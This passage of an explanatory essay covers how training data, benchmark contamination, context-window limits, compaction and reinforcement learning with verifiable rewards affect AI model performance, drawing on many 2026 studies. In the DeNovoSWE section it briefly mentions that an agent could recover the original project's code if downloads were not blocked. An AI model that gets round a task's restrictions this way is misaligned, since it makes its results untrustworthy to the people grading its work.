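Programming languages allow a similar experiment on useful work, because the same exercise can be solved in every language. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) translated 227 hard exercises into nine languages. To gauge how much training data each language has, they counted its projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Python had 21.5 million and Java 18.7 million. Five less common languages ranged from R, with 981,000, down to Racket, with 22,200. Gleam had 2,900 and MoonBit 400, and most of these projects were too recent to be in the training data of the models tested.

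The four models, from 2024 and 2025, solved 59–89% of the exercises in Python and Java, 27–84% in the five less common languages and 0–1% in Gleam and MoonBit. Racket has about a thousandth as many projects as Python, but no model scored below 27% in it. Scores therefore fell much less with a thousandth of the data than with almost none. A moderate amount of data in a new language seems to let a model use what it learned from other languages.

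Giagnorio and colleagues then continued the pretraining of open models on the little Gleam and MoonBit code they could find, which raised scores to about 15%. This works only on a base model, meaning one that has not yet learned to follow instructions, because further pretraining can damage that ability. They got around the problem by arithmetic on the parameters:

new model = retrained base + (instruction-following model − original base)

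The bracket contains everything that instruction training changed, and adding it to the retrained base model restores the ability to follow instructions. Scores rose above 25% but stayed well below those for Python.

A more extreme test uses esoteric languages, which people design as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single symbol, and programs in Shakespeare read like the script of a play. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models 80 short exercises. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript but 0 to 11% in five esoteric languages, even with the full documentation in the prompt. Adding three worked examples raised the average by only 0.8 points.

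Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference mainly to lack of familiarity. That's probably too strong, because the languages are also designed to be awkward and there is no human baseline. People, too, would find it much harder to sort a list in Brainfuck than in Python. The order of the scores also doesn't match the amount of public code. The best score in Befunge-98, which has 86 tagged projects on GitHub, was 11.2%, while the best in Brainfuck, which has 2,028, was 6.2%. Gleam and MoonBit are better evidence about familiarity because programmers use them for ordinary work.

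### Training on the test task

If practice matters this much, a benchmark score partly reflects how much a model was trained on that kind of question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". A developer can do this without cheating, for example by including exam-style questions in pretraining but none from the exam itself.

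They took 53 base models and compared scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. To separate practice from sheer scale, they fitted this equation:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, and C is its pretraining computation, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Accuracy stays at the guessing rate r until log C reaches c, then rises with slope α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K, which looks like a substantial improvement in training methods.

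Next they fine-tuned all 53 models, training each one a little further on the same set of about 100,000 exam questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The advantage of the newer models shrank to 0.5 points on MMLU and 0.1 on GSM8K, neither distinguishable from zero. Older models gained a lot from the extra training and newer ones gained little, presumably because the newer ones had already trained on similar material.

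Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created the gap deliberately. They fine-tuned a random half of the older models on the practice material, and that half then scored 9 points higher than the other on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The difference vanished once they fine-tuned the other half too.

Part of what models learn from practice is the test format. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage when the researchers scored each model using the probability it assigned to the text of each answer. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice with lettered options, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points.

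None of the models had more than 70 billion parameters, and all are now old, so the result doesn't show that recent progress is an illusion. Training on a task also produces real skill, and someone who just needs exam questions answered has no reason to care how a model became good at them. The source of the skill matters when people use a benchmark score to predict performance on a different task, which the developer may not have trained the model to do.

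### Contamination and the SWE-bench Verified audit

Contamination is narrower than practice because it means the model has trained on the actual test problems. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents that OpenAI released in 2024, was especially vulnerable because its 500 problems are real bug reports from popular Python projects, and the fixes are public.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of an AI coding benchmark and recommended that developers stop using it. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct fixes.

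The two faults make each other worse. Suppose a test requires a particular function name that the bug report never mentions. An agent that solves the problem from the report alone will probably fail, while an agent whose model learned the original fix in training may pass. Those 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark, so a score far above 84% probably depends partly on luck or memory. OpenAI audited problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the rest of the set. The audit also doesn't establish how many points contamination added to any model's score.

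### Manufacturing the missing data

When training data is scarce, developers can use models to generate more, if they filter out the bad examples. Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, did this for FORM, a language particle physicists use to process very long algebraic expressions. Without documentation, none of the large open models tested, some with hundreds of billions of parameters, could write a program that ran for any of 100 tasks described in plain English.

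Chargeishvili had one of those models, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, write about 10,000 candidate programs. The FORM software ran each program, and the model used any error messages to try to fix it. Chargeishvili discarded programs that still failed or gave trivial output, and a second model checked that each remaining program matched its instruction. Together with some tutorial code and questions about the language, these programs made up 4,633 training examples. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a model with only 8 billion parameters, on these examples took about 35 minutes with one graphics processor.

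After training, 83% of the small model's programs for the 100 tasks ran, but it got only 18.0% exactly right on the 89 tasks with a definite output to compare. The best of the larger models, which had part of a FORM guide in the prompt, got 5.6%. Some instructions allowed more than one program, so these exact-match scores are lower bounds. Even so, the small model learned to write valid FORM much better than it learned to solve problems in it. It scored 97.7% on 664 fully specified calculations that closely resembled its training examples.

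*DeNovoSWE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to whole software projects. Public code is plentiful, but most of it is finished work, with no record of how someone got from a description to a complete program. *DeNovoSWE* therefore turns existing projects into tasks in which an agent gets only the documentation and must write the project from scratch.

They started with public projects that they could install and run automatically. They kept those that passed at least 90% of their own tests and whose tests ran more than half of the code. They then ran each project's tests and recorded which functions the tests used. Agents built on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 divided each project into its main capabilities and wrote a chapter of documentation on each capability. One agent wrote a draft, a second looked for missing details, and a third made repairs. The cycle repeated if large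 gaps remained. The documentation had to describe everything the tests depend on without prescribing the internal design.

They then deleted the source code and the tests from the agent's workspace. They also removed the project's history and any stored copies of the package, and blocked commands that would download it, because an agent could otherwise recover the original instead of writing a new version. This produced 4,818 tasks. In the median task, 79 tests check code spread over nine files.

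To train models on the tasks, Zhao and colleagues needed examples of good attempts. They had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a strong open model, try each task three times, and three more times if no attempt was perfect. Few attempts at the hardest projects passed every test, so the researchers set the threshold for keeping an attempt at 90% of the tests for the easiest projects and 60% for the hardest. They then fine-tuned two smaller models on the attempts they kept, about 11,000 in total.

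| Model | Before | After training on bug fixes only | After training on DeNovoSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 5.8% | 29.2% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 43.8% | Not tested | 50.0% |

The scores are from Doc2Repo, a separate set of 50 tasks of the same kind. Qwen3-30B's gain is very large, but training on a different task, fixing bugs in existing projects, also produced more than half of it. Training on one kind of software work evidently transfers to another, although part of the improvement may come from learning to use the scaffold's tools.

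The newer Qwen3.5-35B gained only 6.2 points, a small difference on a test of 50 tasks. Its developers had probably already trained it on similar material, which would match what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found with exam questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose attempts both models learned to imitate, scores 56.6%. Imitation is a good way to bring a weaker model close to a stronger one, but it shows little about how the strongest models can improve. They have to learn from their own attempts, through reinforcement learning.

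Companies are now building this kind of pipeline on an industrial scale. *SWE-Hub* (Baidu's Qianfan Team, 2026) describes a "data factory" that takes in public projects and automatically makes each one installable and testable. One part inserts small bugs, and another creates faults that involve several files, along with a complaint in the style of a user. A third removes working code and has an agent rebuild it from a specification. All of this relies on tests that a computer can run, and nothing comparable exists for work where only an expert can tell a good result from a bad one.

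### Computer use

Using a computer through its screen seems like a natural test of whether a model's performance depends on how much of a task it has seen in training. The web contains plenty of writing about software but few recordings of people using it. When Xie and colleagues introduced the OSWorld benchmark in 2024, the best model completed about 12% of the tasks. They attributed the failures mainly to poor skill at locating things on the screen and poor knowledge of how the programs work. A model could learn both from recordings of people at work.

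By May 2025 the best score had risen to the 42.5% that Ho reported. An improvement that fast shows that the early weakness was not permanent. Developers were by then training models specifically to use computers, but the improvement doesn't show that this training was the cause, because models improved at almost everything that year. If a shortage of data had been the main obstacle and developers were removing it, computer use should have been catching up with software. METR found similar growth in both, possibly because software was also getting large amounts of new training material. OSWorld scores can't separate these explanations without information about what each developer trained on, which most keep secret.

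### Do models go beyond their data?

In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) argue that models extrapolate from their training data but can't reason the way people do. Their example is the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", which a model completes with 12. The usual continuation of "8 + 3 =" is 11, so the model isn't just repeating common text. In their view, the examples in the prompt direct the model to a slightly altered version of something it learned in training, and it can't do tasks for which it has no such starting point.

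As evidence of that limit, they cite experiments in which GPT-4 had to plan how to rearrange coloured blocks. It solved about 36% of the problems, compared with 78% for non-experts. When the experimenters replaced the ordinary words with unrelated ones but kept the logic the same, GPT-4 solved none when given no example. This fits the cipher results, but GPT-4 dates from 2023.

The best recent evidence against such a limit comes from the same tests in esoteric languages that had seemed to confirm it. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) repeated the exercises in four of the five languages, this time with the models working as agents that could edit files and run programs any number of times. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the exercises and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%.

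The strongest agents mostly avoided writing Brainfuck by hand. In one exercise, Opus 4.6 first submitted a handwritten Brainfuck program, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated a Brainfuck program 13 times as long, and this one passed. The instructions hadn't suggested this approach. Python let the model name memory cells and reuse code, neither of which Brainfuck allows.

| What GPT-5.4 could do | Exercises solved, out of 80 |
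|---|---|
| Read the documentation and answer once | 2 |
| Correct its answer up to five times after seeing the program's output | 5 |
| Work as an agent, but write Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Work as an agent and generate Brainfuck from another language | 79 |

Supporters of the data account can cite the last step, because the agent succeeded by turning an unfamiliar task into Python programming, which it had practised more than almost anything else. JavaScript and Rust worked about as well as Python for GPT-5.4, which suggests that any familiar language would work. But people also solve new problems by reducing them to familiar ones, and finding the reduction was the hard part. GPT-5.4 also solved 29 exercises without this reduction, compared with 2 when it had to reply in a single answer.

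Differences between models are harder to explain by the amount of training data alone. All six agents in the study had presumably seen very little Brainfuck, and they all scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, but their Brainfuck scores ranged from 5% to 98.8%. How much a model can do with unfamiliar material therefore depends on something that varies between models and that SWE-bench Verified doesn't measure well.

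Sharma and colleagues tried to find out what the weaker agents lacked. Written instructions to use a generator made almost no difference. A library of ready-made Python functions for building generators, without any solved exercises, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12 to 64 out of 80 and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 4 to 7. Evidently Sonnet could use the strategy but couldn't build the tools for it, while Haiku couldn't combine the tools even when it had them.

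The result also extends to Cangjie, a programming language that people use for real work. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) reports that an agent that learned Cangjie by exploring its documentation and testing code did significantly better than models fine-tuned on the language or given relevant extracts. Like the Brainfuck agents, this agent needs good documentation and a way to run code.

A shortage of data on a task therefore limits models less than the single-answer tests suggested, at least for the strongest agents. They still need a familiar method that leads to the result and a way to check whether it worked. In the esoteric-language tests, only the language was unfamiliar, and the best models could already solve the standard exercises in Python. In First Proof, the mathematical problems themselves were new, and the best model solved six of the ten. However, mathematics is among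 the subjects on which models have had the most training.

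## The context window: how much of a task a model can hold

The Brainfuck agents made up for missing training data partly because everything they needed, from the documentation to the latest error message, fitted into the context window. Many larger jobs don't fit. A program of 500,000 lines, at roughly 10 tokens a line, comes to about 5 million tokens. OpenAI's documentation page for its flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. An agent running on Astra could fit less than a fifth of that program in its context window at once.

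### Why the window has a limit

Language models connect one piece of text to another through a mechanism called attention. For each token, every layer of the model computes a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. The model compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens before it, and the better the match, the more of the earlier token's value it mixes in. When a model reaches a variable name in a program, for example, a strong match with the line that defined the variable brings in information about what it contains. The weight of an earlier token j is

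w_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)

Here q is the current token's query, k_j is the key of token j, and d is the length of these lists. The sum runs over all the tokens so far, so the weights add up to 1.

Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons. A million tokens require about 500 billion comparisons, which the model repeats many times in each layer.

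Memory is the other cost. The model keeps the keys and values of every token in the window, since computing them again for each new token would be far too slow. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values (called key-value heads), and each key or value has 128 numbers of 2 bytes. One token therefore takes

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. That's about 328 KB per token, or 328 GB for a million tokens. The model's 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB at the same precision, so a million-token session would need more than twice as much memory as the model itself. A company can serve many users with one copy of the parameters, but each session needs its own keys and values.

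Llama's designers had already made the keys and values eight times smaller by having groups of eight queries share a key and a value. Other designs compress the keys and values, or restrict some layers to nearby tokens. These methods make long windows practical, but they can leave the model with less detail about distant text.

Training for a long window may also hurt performance. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compared models trained with windows of different sizes and found that longer windows helped only up to roughly 10 to 100 times the average length of the test text. Beyond that, the models stopped improving or got worse, both at predicting text and at answering questions from memory.

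### Stated size and effective context

A model that accepts a million tokens can still fail to use information reliably across all of them. The part of the window over which it does so is its effective context. The attention formula suggests one reason for the gap. If only one earlier token matters, and its match with the query scores 10 points higher than all the others, which score the same, it gets 96% of the attention weight among 1,000 tokens but only 2% among a million. This example exaggerates the problem, because real models make many comparisons in parallel and can learn sharper matches, but it shows why a match that works well in a short text may not be good enough in a long one.

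Early tests required the model to find a sentence hidden in a long text. In 2023, "Lost in the Middle" found that models made the least use of information in the middle of the text, and the RULER benchmark later added harder searches. The best models have now nearly solved searches of this kind. In MRCR, a current version, a long conversation contains eight very similar requests, and the model must reproduce the answer to a particular one. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 96.3% on the longest inputs.

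Scores are lower when the model has to combine what it finds. GraphWalks fills the window with a list of links between points, and the model must follow the links outwards from one point. Agentpedia, a website that quotes Anthropic's own figures, gives the scores below.

| Test | Model | Score on shorter input | Score on longer input |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) |
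| MRCR | GPT-6 Astra | 100% (256,000–512,000) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |
| GraphWalks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 out of 100 (256,000) | 68.1 (1 million) |
| GraphWalks | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256,000) | 79.4 (1 million) |

The developers measured all of these themselves. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) independently tested 26 slightly older models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. It averaged each model's results twice, first over lengths up to 128,000 tokens and then over lengths up to a million. The second average was 24.3% lower than the first for the typical model, 8.5% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, and 60.5% lower for GLM-4.7 with reasoning turned off.

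These averages understate the decline, because the longer range includes the shorter one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval score fell from 85 to 50. Lengths above 128,000 tokens make up 88% of the longer range, so the model must have averaged about 45 on them. Its score for learning a classification from examples in the prompt hardly fell, and was 98 over the full range. In many models, scores for understanding code also fell less than those for retrieval. For models with smaller windows, some of the decline occurs because ATLAS cuts out the middle of any input that exceeds the model's stated window.

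*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tests two abilities that matter more to an agent than finding a sentence. The first is state tracking, which means working out how things stand after a long series of changes. In the simplest task, the model reads a long list of swaps between balls under cups and must give their final positions. In another, it reads the original files of a real software project and a long series of edits, and must reproduce a few lines of the final version. The second ability is pattern learning, such as predicting a chess player's next move from a record of that player's games.

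GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and three other commercial models scored nearly perfectly on recall at 512,000 tokens. On the cups task and two similar ones, the same models often did no better than simple strategies such as guessing. In state tracking, a single missed swap can make the final answer wrong. A model that handled 99.99% of swaps correctly would get through 10,000 of them without a mistake only 37% of the time.

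The researchers told the models not to solve these tasks with code, though an agent could track the cups with a few lines of Python. They wanted to learn how models handle situations too loosely structured for a program, such as keeping track of who has agreed to what in a long negotiation. They also limited how much reasoning the models could write, and some ran out of room before they had an answer. The scores are therefore probably lower than the same models could reach with a higher limit.

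The pattern-learning results are more surprising, because more games by the same player should make the next move easier to predict. Extra examples did sometimes help at moderate lengths, but performance declined at long lengths.

Length explains only part of the difficulty of long inputs. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested leading models on inputs of about 128,000 tokens. They did well on the simplest tasks, but their performance fell sharply as the tasks became more complicated. This agrees with METR's finding that questions about long videos are hardly more difficult than questions about short ones. A model can handle a lot of irrelevant text, but has much more trouble when the answer depends on most of the text.

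Some recent models also still have trouble using evidence in the middle of the context. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that two strong open models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, lost accuracy between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens and used evidence least well when it was near the middle.

### Learning a rule and acquiring a skill

Training changes a model's parameters, but text in the context window is only input to the model. If an agent spends a day discovering how a company's software behaves, its parameters don't change. The next session starts without that knowledge unless the agent or its scaffold saved it.

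Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench to measure how well models learn from information in the context window. Specialists wrote 500 contexts containing information that models couldn't have learned in training, spending about 20 hours on each. They invented some of the material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, and altered real material or used very obscure or recent sources for the rest. Without the contexts, models solved under 1% of the benchmark's 1,899 tasks.

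In one task, a model gets the manual for an invented drone-delivery system, and a user who wants an urgent delivery of hazardous goods demands a command that skips the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the manual contains no such command. But the safe alternative it proposed left out the required request for airspace clearance and did not fill in the drone's number or destination. The response met two of the task's four criteria.

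A model solves a task only if it meets all of the specialists' criteria, which average 16.6 per task. The best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and ten leading models averaged 17.2%. Models did worst on tasks that required them to discover a rule from data or work inside a simulated system, solving 11.8% of these. They did much better on tasks that required looking up and applying written regulations.

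The scoring makes these results look worse than they are. If a model's mistakes were independent, it could meet 92% of the criteria and still solve only 24% of the tasks. Mistakes probably cluster within tasks, so the actual share of criteria met is likely lower than 92%, but it must be well above 24%. The main results also include no human baseline, and a person given an hour with an unfamiliar manual would miss some criteria too. The scores date from early 2026, so current models would probably do better.

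Even so, CL-bench shows failures that a larger context window wouldn't have prevented. Its inputs average only 10,400 tokens, a small part of the window, yet GPT-5.1 ignored relevant information in 55% of its failed answers and misapplied it in 62% (many had both problems). Giving GPT-5.1 more room to reason raised its score by only 2.5 points.

A stronger claim is that a model can learn a rule from its prompt, but not the skill that comes from long practice. In the standard example, a model can play legal chess moves after reading the rules, but it can't play like a grandmaster after reading a few thousand games, although grandmasters learn from a comparable number. Much expertise is like this, because people can't write it down in a form others can use. On this view, a model will struggle with any project that develops its own specialised theory or methods, because training can't have given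 it the necessary fluency.

The way attention works lends this some support. Reading a game adds keys and values to the window, but doesn't change the procedure that the model applies to the next position. The decline in pattern learning at long lengths is also consistent with this. But an agent can also store a skill by writing a program. The best Brainfuck agents did this with their generators, and an agent that knows only the rules of chess could write a program that searches for good moves. This works for skills that a computer can carry out and test, but it won't help an agent learn which of a client's complaints to take seriously.

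### What the remedies lose

Agents work around the limits of the context window by searching, taking notes, summarising and dividing up the work, but each method leaves out some information.

**Search** is the simplest method. The project stays on disk, and the agent searches for a name or phrase and opens only the files that contain it. An agent that changes a function can find every line that calls it, even in a program of 5 million tokens. But the agent finds only what it searches for. Another part of the program might rely on the function returning its results in alphabetical order, for example. If no line mentions this, the agent won't discover the problem until something breaks.

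Notes saved in files let an agent keep what it has learned when its context window fills up or a session ends. Anthropic claims that Claude Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens and improves its work by using its own notes. The model's window holds only one million tokens, so this claim must be about the model and its memory system together.

The agent must choose what to write down before it knows what will matter. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* gives some idea of how much this difficulty lowers performance. The benchmark has six sequences of related tasks, with 301 tasks in total. In one sequence, the agent fixes 19 issues in the same software project and scores higher if it needs fewer steps, so it benefits from remembering how the project works. In another, it plays poker against an opponent with fixed weaknesses. A score of 0 matches a reference system that starts afresh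 on every task, and a score of 1 is a reference ceiling.

| What the agent keeps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The full history, in the window | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| A notepad | 0.132 | 0.104 |

Both models did clearly worse with notes than with the full history. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with notes, but its scores were near zero either way. With Mem0, a memory tool, GPT-5.4 scored 0.148, better than with a notepad but still below the full history. The best system got only a fifth of the way to the ceiling.

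**Compaction** is now the usual method in long sessions. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes how it works. When the space left in the window falls below a threshold, the scaffold prompts the model to summarise the work so far. The scaffold then starts a new context with that summary and the last few steps in full, and the agent carries on as if the summary were the whole history. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems compact the context well before the window is full, because performance starts to decline earlier.

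A long task needs many rounds of compaction. *RECAP* (2026) points out that each new summary covers the previous summary and everything since, so a detail from the first hour has to survive every round. A detail with a 95% chance of surviving each round has about a 60% chance of surviving ten. Training a model to summarise better is also hard, because a bad summary may do no harm until many steps later, when it is difficult to tell which summary caused the problem.

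Summaries can also introduce errors. An agent might guess that a bug is in the code that reads dates. If the summary records that guess as a fact, the agent will rely on it for the rest of the task. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) proposes checking each entry before adding it to the summary. The check keeps entries that come from command output or an earlier approved summary and removes unsupported reasoning.

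One experiment suggests that shortening an agent's context can do more harm than leaving it long. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compares agents on tasks of increasing length under three conditions. With the ordinary history, each doubling of task length cut the odds of success by about 36%. Padding the context made no measurable difference to that rate, but with a compressed context, each doubling cut the odds by half. The experimenters concluded that agents do worse on longer tasks because they have to carry out more steps that depend on one another, regardless of how long the text is. They warn against crude shortening, but careful summaries would presumably do less damage.

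OpenAI now combines several of these methods. In its launch announcement, the company acknowledges that each compaction can lose details, such as why a fix failed. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra can keep notes across several windows and search the earlier windows for anything the notes left out. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature and did not report any measurement of its benefit in the announcement.

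**Dividing the work** gives each part of a task its own window. A main agent assigns the parts to sub-agents, which send back short reports. Six agents with Astra's window could together hold the whole 5-million-token program. But no single agent holds all of it, and each sub-agent writes its report without access to the others' findings. If one sub-agent's code stores times in Greenwich Mean Time and another's reads them as local time, the parts may pass their own tests but fail when combined. Division therefore works best for jobs with independent parts, such as METR's thousand separate maths problems. Developers use all four methods together on long software projects.

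### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

How well a model remembers can affect its score more than anything else about a test, as results on ARC-AGI-3 show. In that benchmark's games, players have to discover both the rules and the goal. To get a human baseline, the ARC Prize Foundation tested about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles. People could solve every game. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

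OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so badly on this test. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old history. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

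In September, ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, on games it doesn't publish. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results, and the table shows four of the six reasoning settings.

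| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The model's parameters were the same in both harnesses, so memory must account for most of the difference. Astra could work out nearly all the games it failed in the Standard harness. Better memory helped more than reasoning did, since Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper, because the model didn't keep repeating work.

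Astra took careful notes in the Standard harness, using a compact notation it invented for the state of each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of moves. These notes were good enough for the highest score in that harness, but they still lost a great deal compared with the Provider Adapter.

The Provider Adapter adds both preserved reasoning and compaction, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. If Astra did no hidden reasoning at the setting in the bottom row of the table, though, the harness had none to preserve, and the 61-point gain there must have come from compaction or some other difference.

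The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol got its 7.8% in the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, not the 99.9% that many news reports used. Astra is a much better player even with poor memory. Sol reached only 38.3% after OpenAI improved its memory, so better memory isn't enough by itself.

Claude Opus 5 may be a more extreme case. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that its harness raised the model's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and a harness built with these games in mind may include help that wouldn't carry over to other tasks. The Next Web reports a similar result from Nvidia.

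These games are also short. ARC Prize's testers attempted about nine in a 90-minute session, or one every ten minutes. A game fills a model's window only because the harness writes out each screen as text. ARC-AGI-3 therefore shows that compaction can preserve what a model needs for a task that has fixed rules and takes a person about ten minutes. A months-long project needs many more rounds of compaction, and its requirements may change.

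Within those limits, Astra performed at human level compared with members of the public who were new to the games. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize doesn't claim that this amounts to artificial general intelligence.

### Models that keep learning after deployment

A more ambitious solution is continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its parameters as it works. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026) explains why current models don't do this. A network spreads what it has learned over the same parameters, so training it on something new can overwrite what it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Giagnorio and colleagues had to work around a version of this problem when they trained models on Gleam and MoonBit. The human brain seems to avoid it by using two systems.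 The hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly.

Safety may be a bigger obstacle than storage, because a developer who has tested a model can't be sure how it will behave after its parameters change. Storage is probably not the main problem, since a separate copy of Llama 3.1 70B for each customer would take 140 GB, less than half the memory needed for the keys and values of a million tokens.

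Researchers disagree about how hard continual learning is to achieve. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" in 2025 and expected the problem to last for years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

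Much of the current work improves what a model does with text. *CompactionRL* and *RECAP* use reinforcement learning to train models to write better summaries. This training changes the parameters only before deployment, so whatever the agent learns during deployment still has to go into the summary. ACE, which GPT-5.4 used on Continual Learning Bench, revises a written playbook after each task and scored only 0.066. None of the twelve systems on that benchmark changes the model's parameters. The two with the highest scores keep the whole history in the window, which works only until the window is full.

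## Outcomes that can be simulated or checked

An easy check can make up for much of what a model missed in training, as it did for the agents that could run and correct their Brainfuck programs.

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an early 2026 Redwood Research essay on software engineering by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, explains that developers can use easy checks in training, both to reward good attempts and to compare training methods. The model can also use such checks while working on a task. It writes tests, runs them, fixes whatever fails and repeats this until the budget runs out. An early mistake then wastes time but seldom ruins the result.

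Some tasks can be checked only during training. A developer can train a forecasting model on questions whose outcomes are already known, but the model can't look up next month's oil price while forecasting it. Greenblatt thinks models do far worse on such tasks than on tasks they can check themselves, and only somewhat worse still on tasks that developers can't readily check either.

He estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on METR's suite. He had expected a factor of four, and now finds a factor well above 100 plausible. These estimates are informal and based on a few demonstrations and his own projects. They apply only where good tests are easy to write and run, and where an agent can improve the program by fixing one failure at a time. Software that runs on many machines at once, or that depends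 on a clever algorithm, is harder to build this way.

### One round of training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can use any result that a program can score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists correct answers, passed tests, satisfied constraints, valid proofs and simulator scores as examples. For questions with a known answer, the reward is usually 1 if the model's final answer matches it and 0 if it doesn't (*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning*, 2026).

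Take the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The model writes eight attempts, each with its reasoning and a final answer in a marked place. A program extracts the eight answers and compares them with the correct one, 400. Suppose two are right. In a common method called GRPO, each attempt then gets a number called its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − m) / s

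Here r_i is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. With two successes in eight, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in right attempts more probable and those in wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these advantages. Real training runs process many questions at once and limit how far the model can change in one step.

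The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so an attempt that reaches 400 by a lucky mistake gets the same reward as a sound one. Every token in a successful attempt also gets the same credit, including tokens in mistaken steps that the model later corrected.

If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of at least one success in eight attempts. At 0.1%, the chance is below 1%. Training therefore works best on tasks the model can already do occasionally, and developers need environments at many levels of difficulty.

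This kind of training may explain why time horizons have grown faster since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, suggests that companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base. If that is right, growth should slow once this training uses a large share of their computing budgets. The post predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It also mentions a competing explanation, that models were using more computation for each answer.

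### Retries, false passes and repairs

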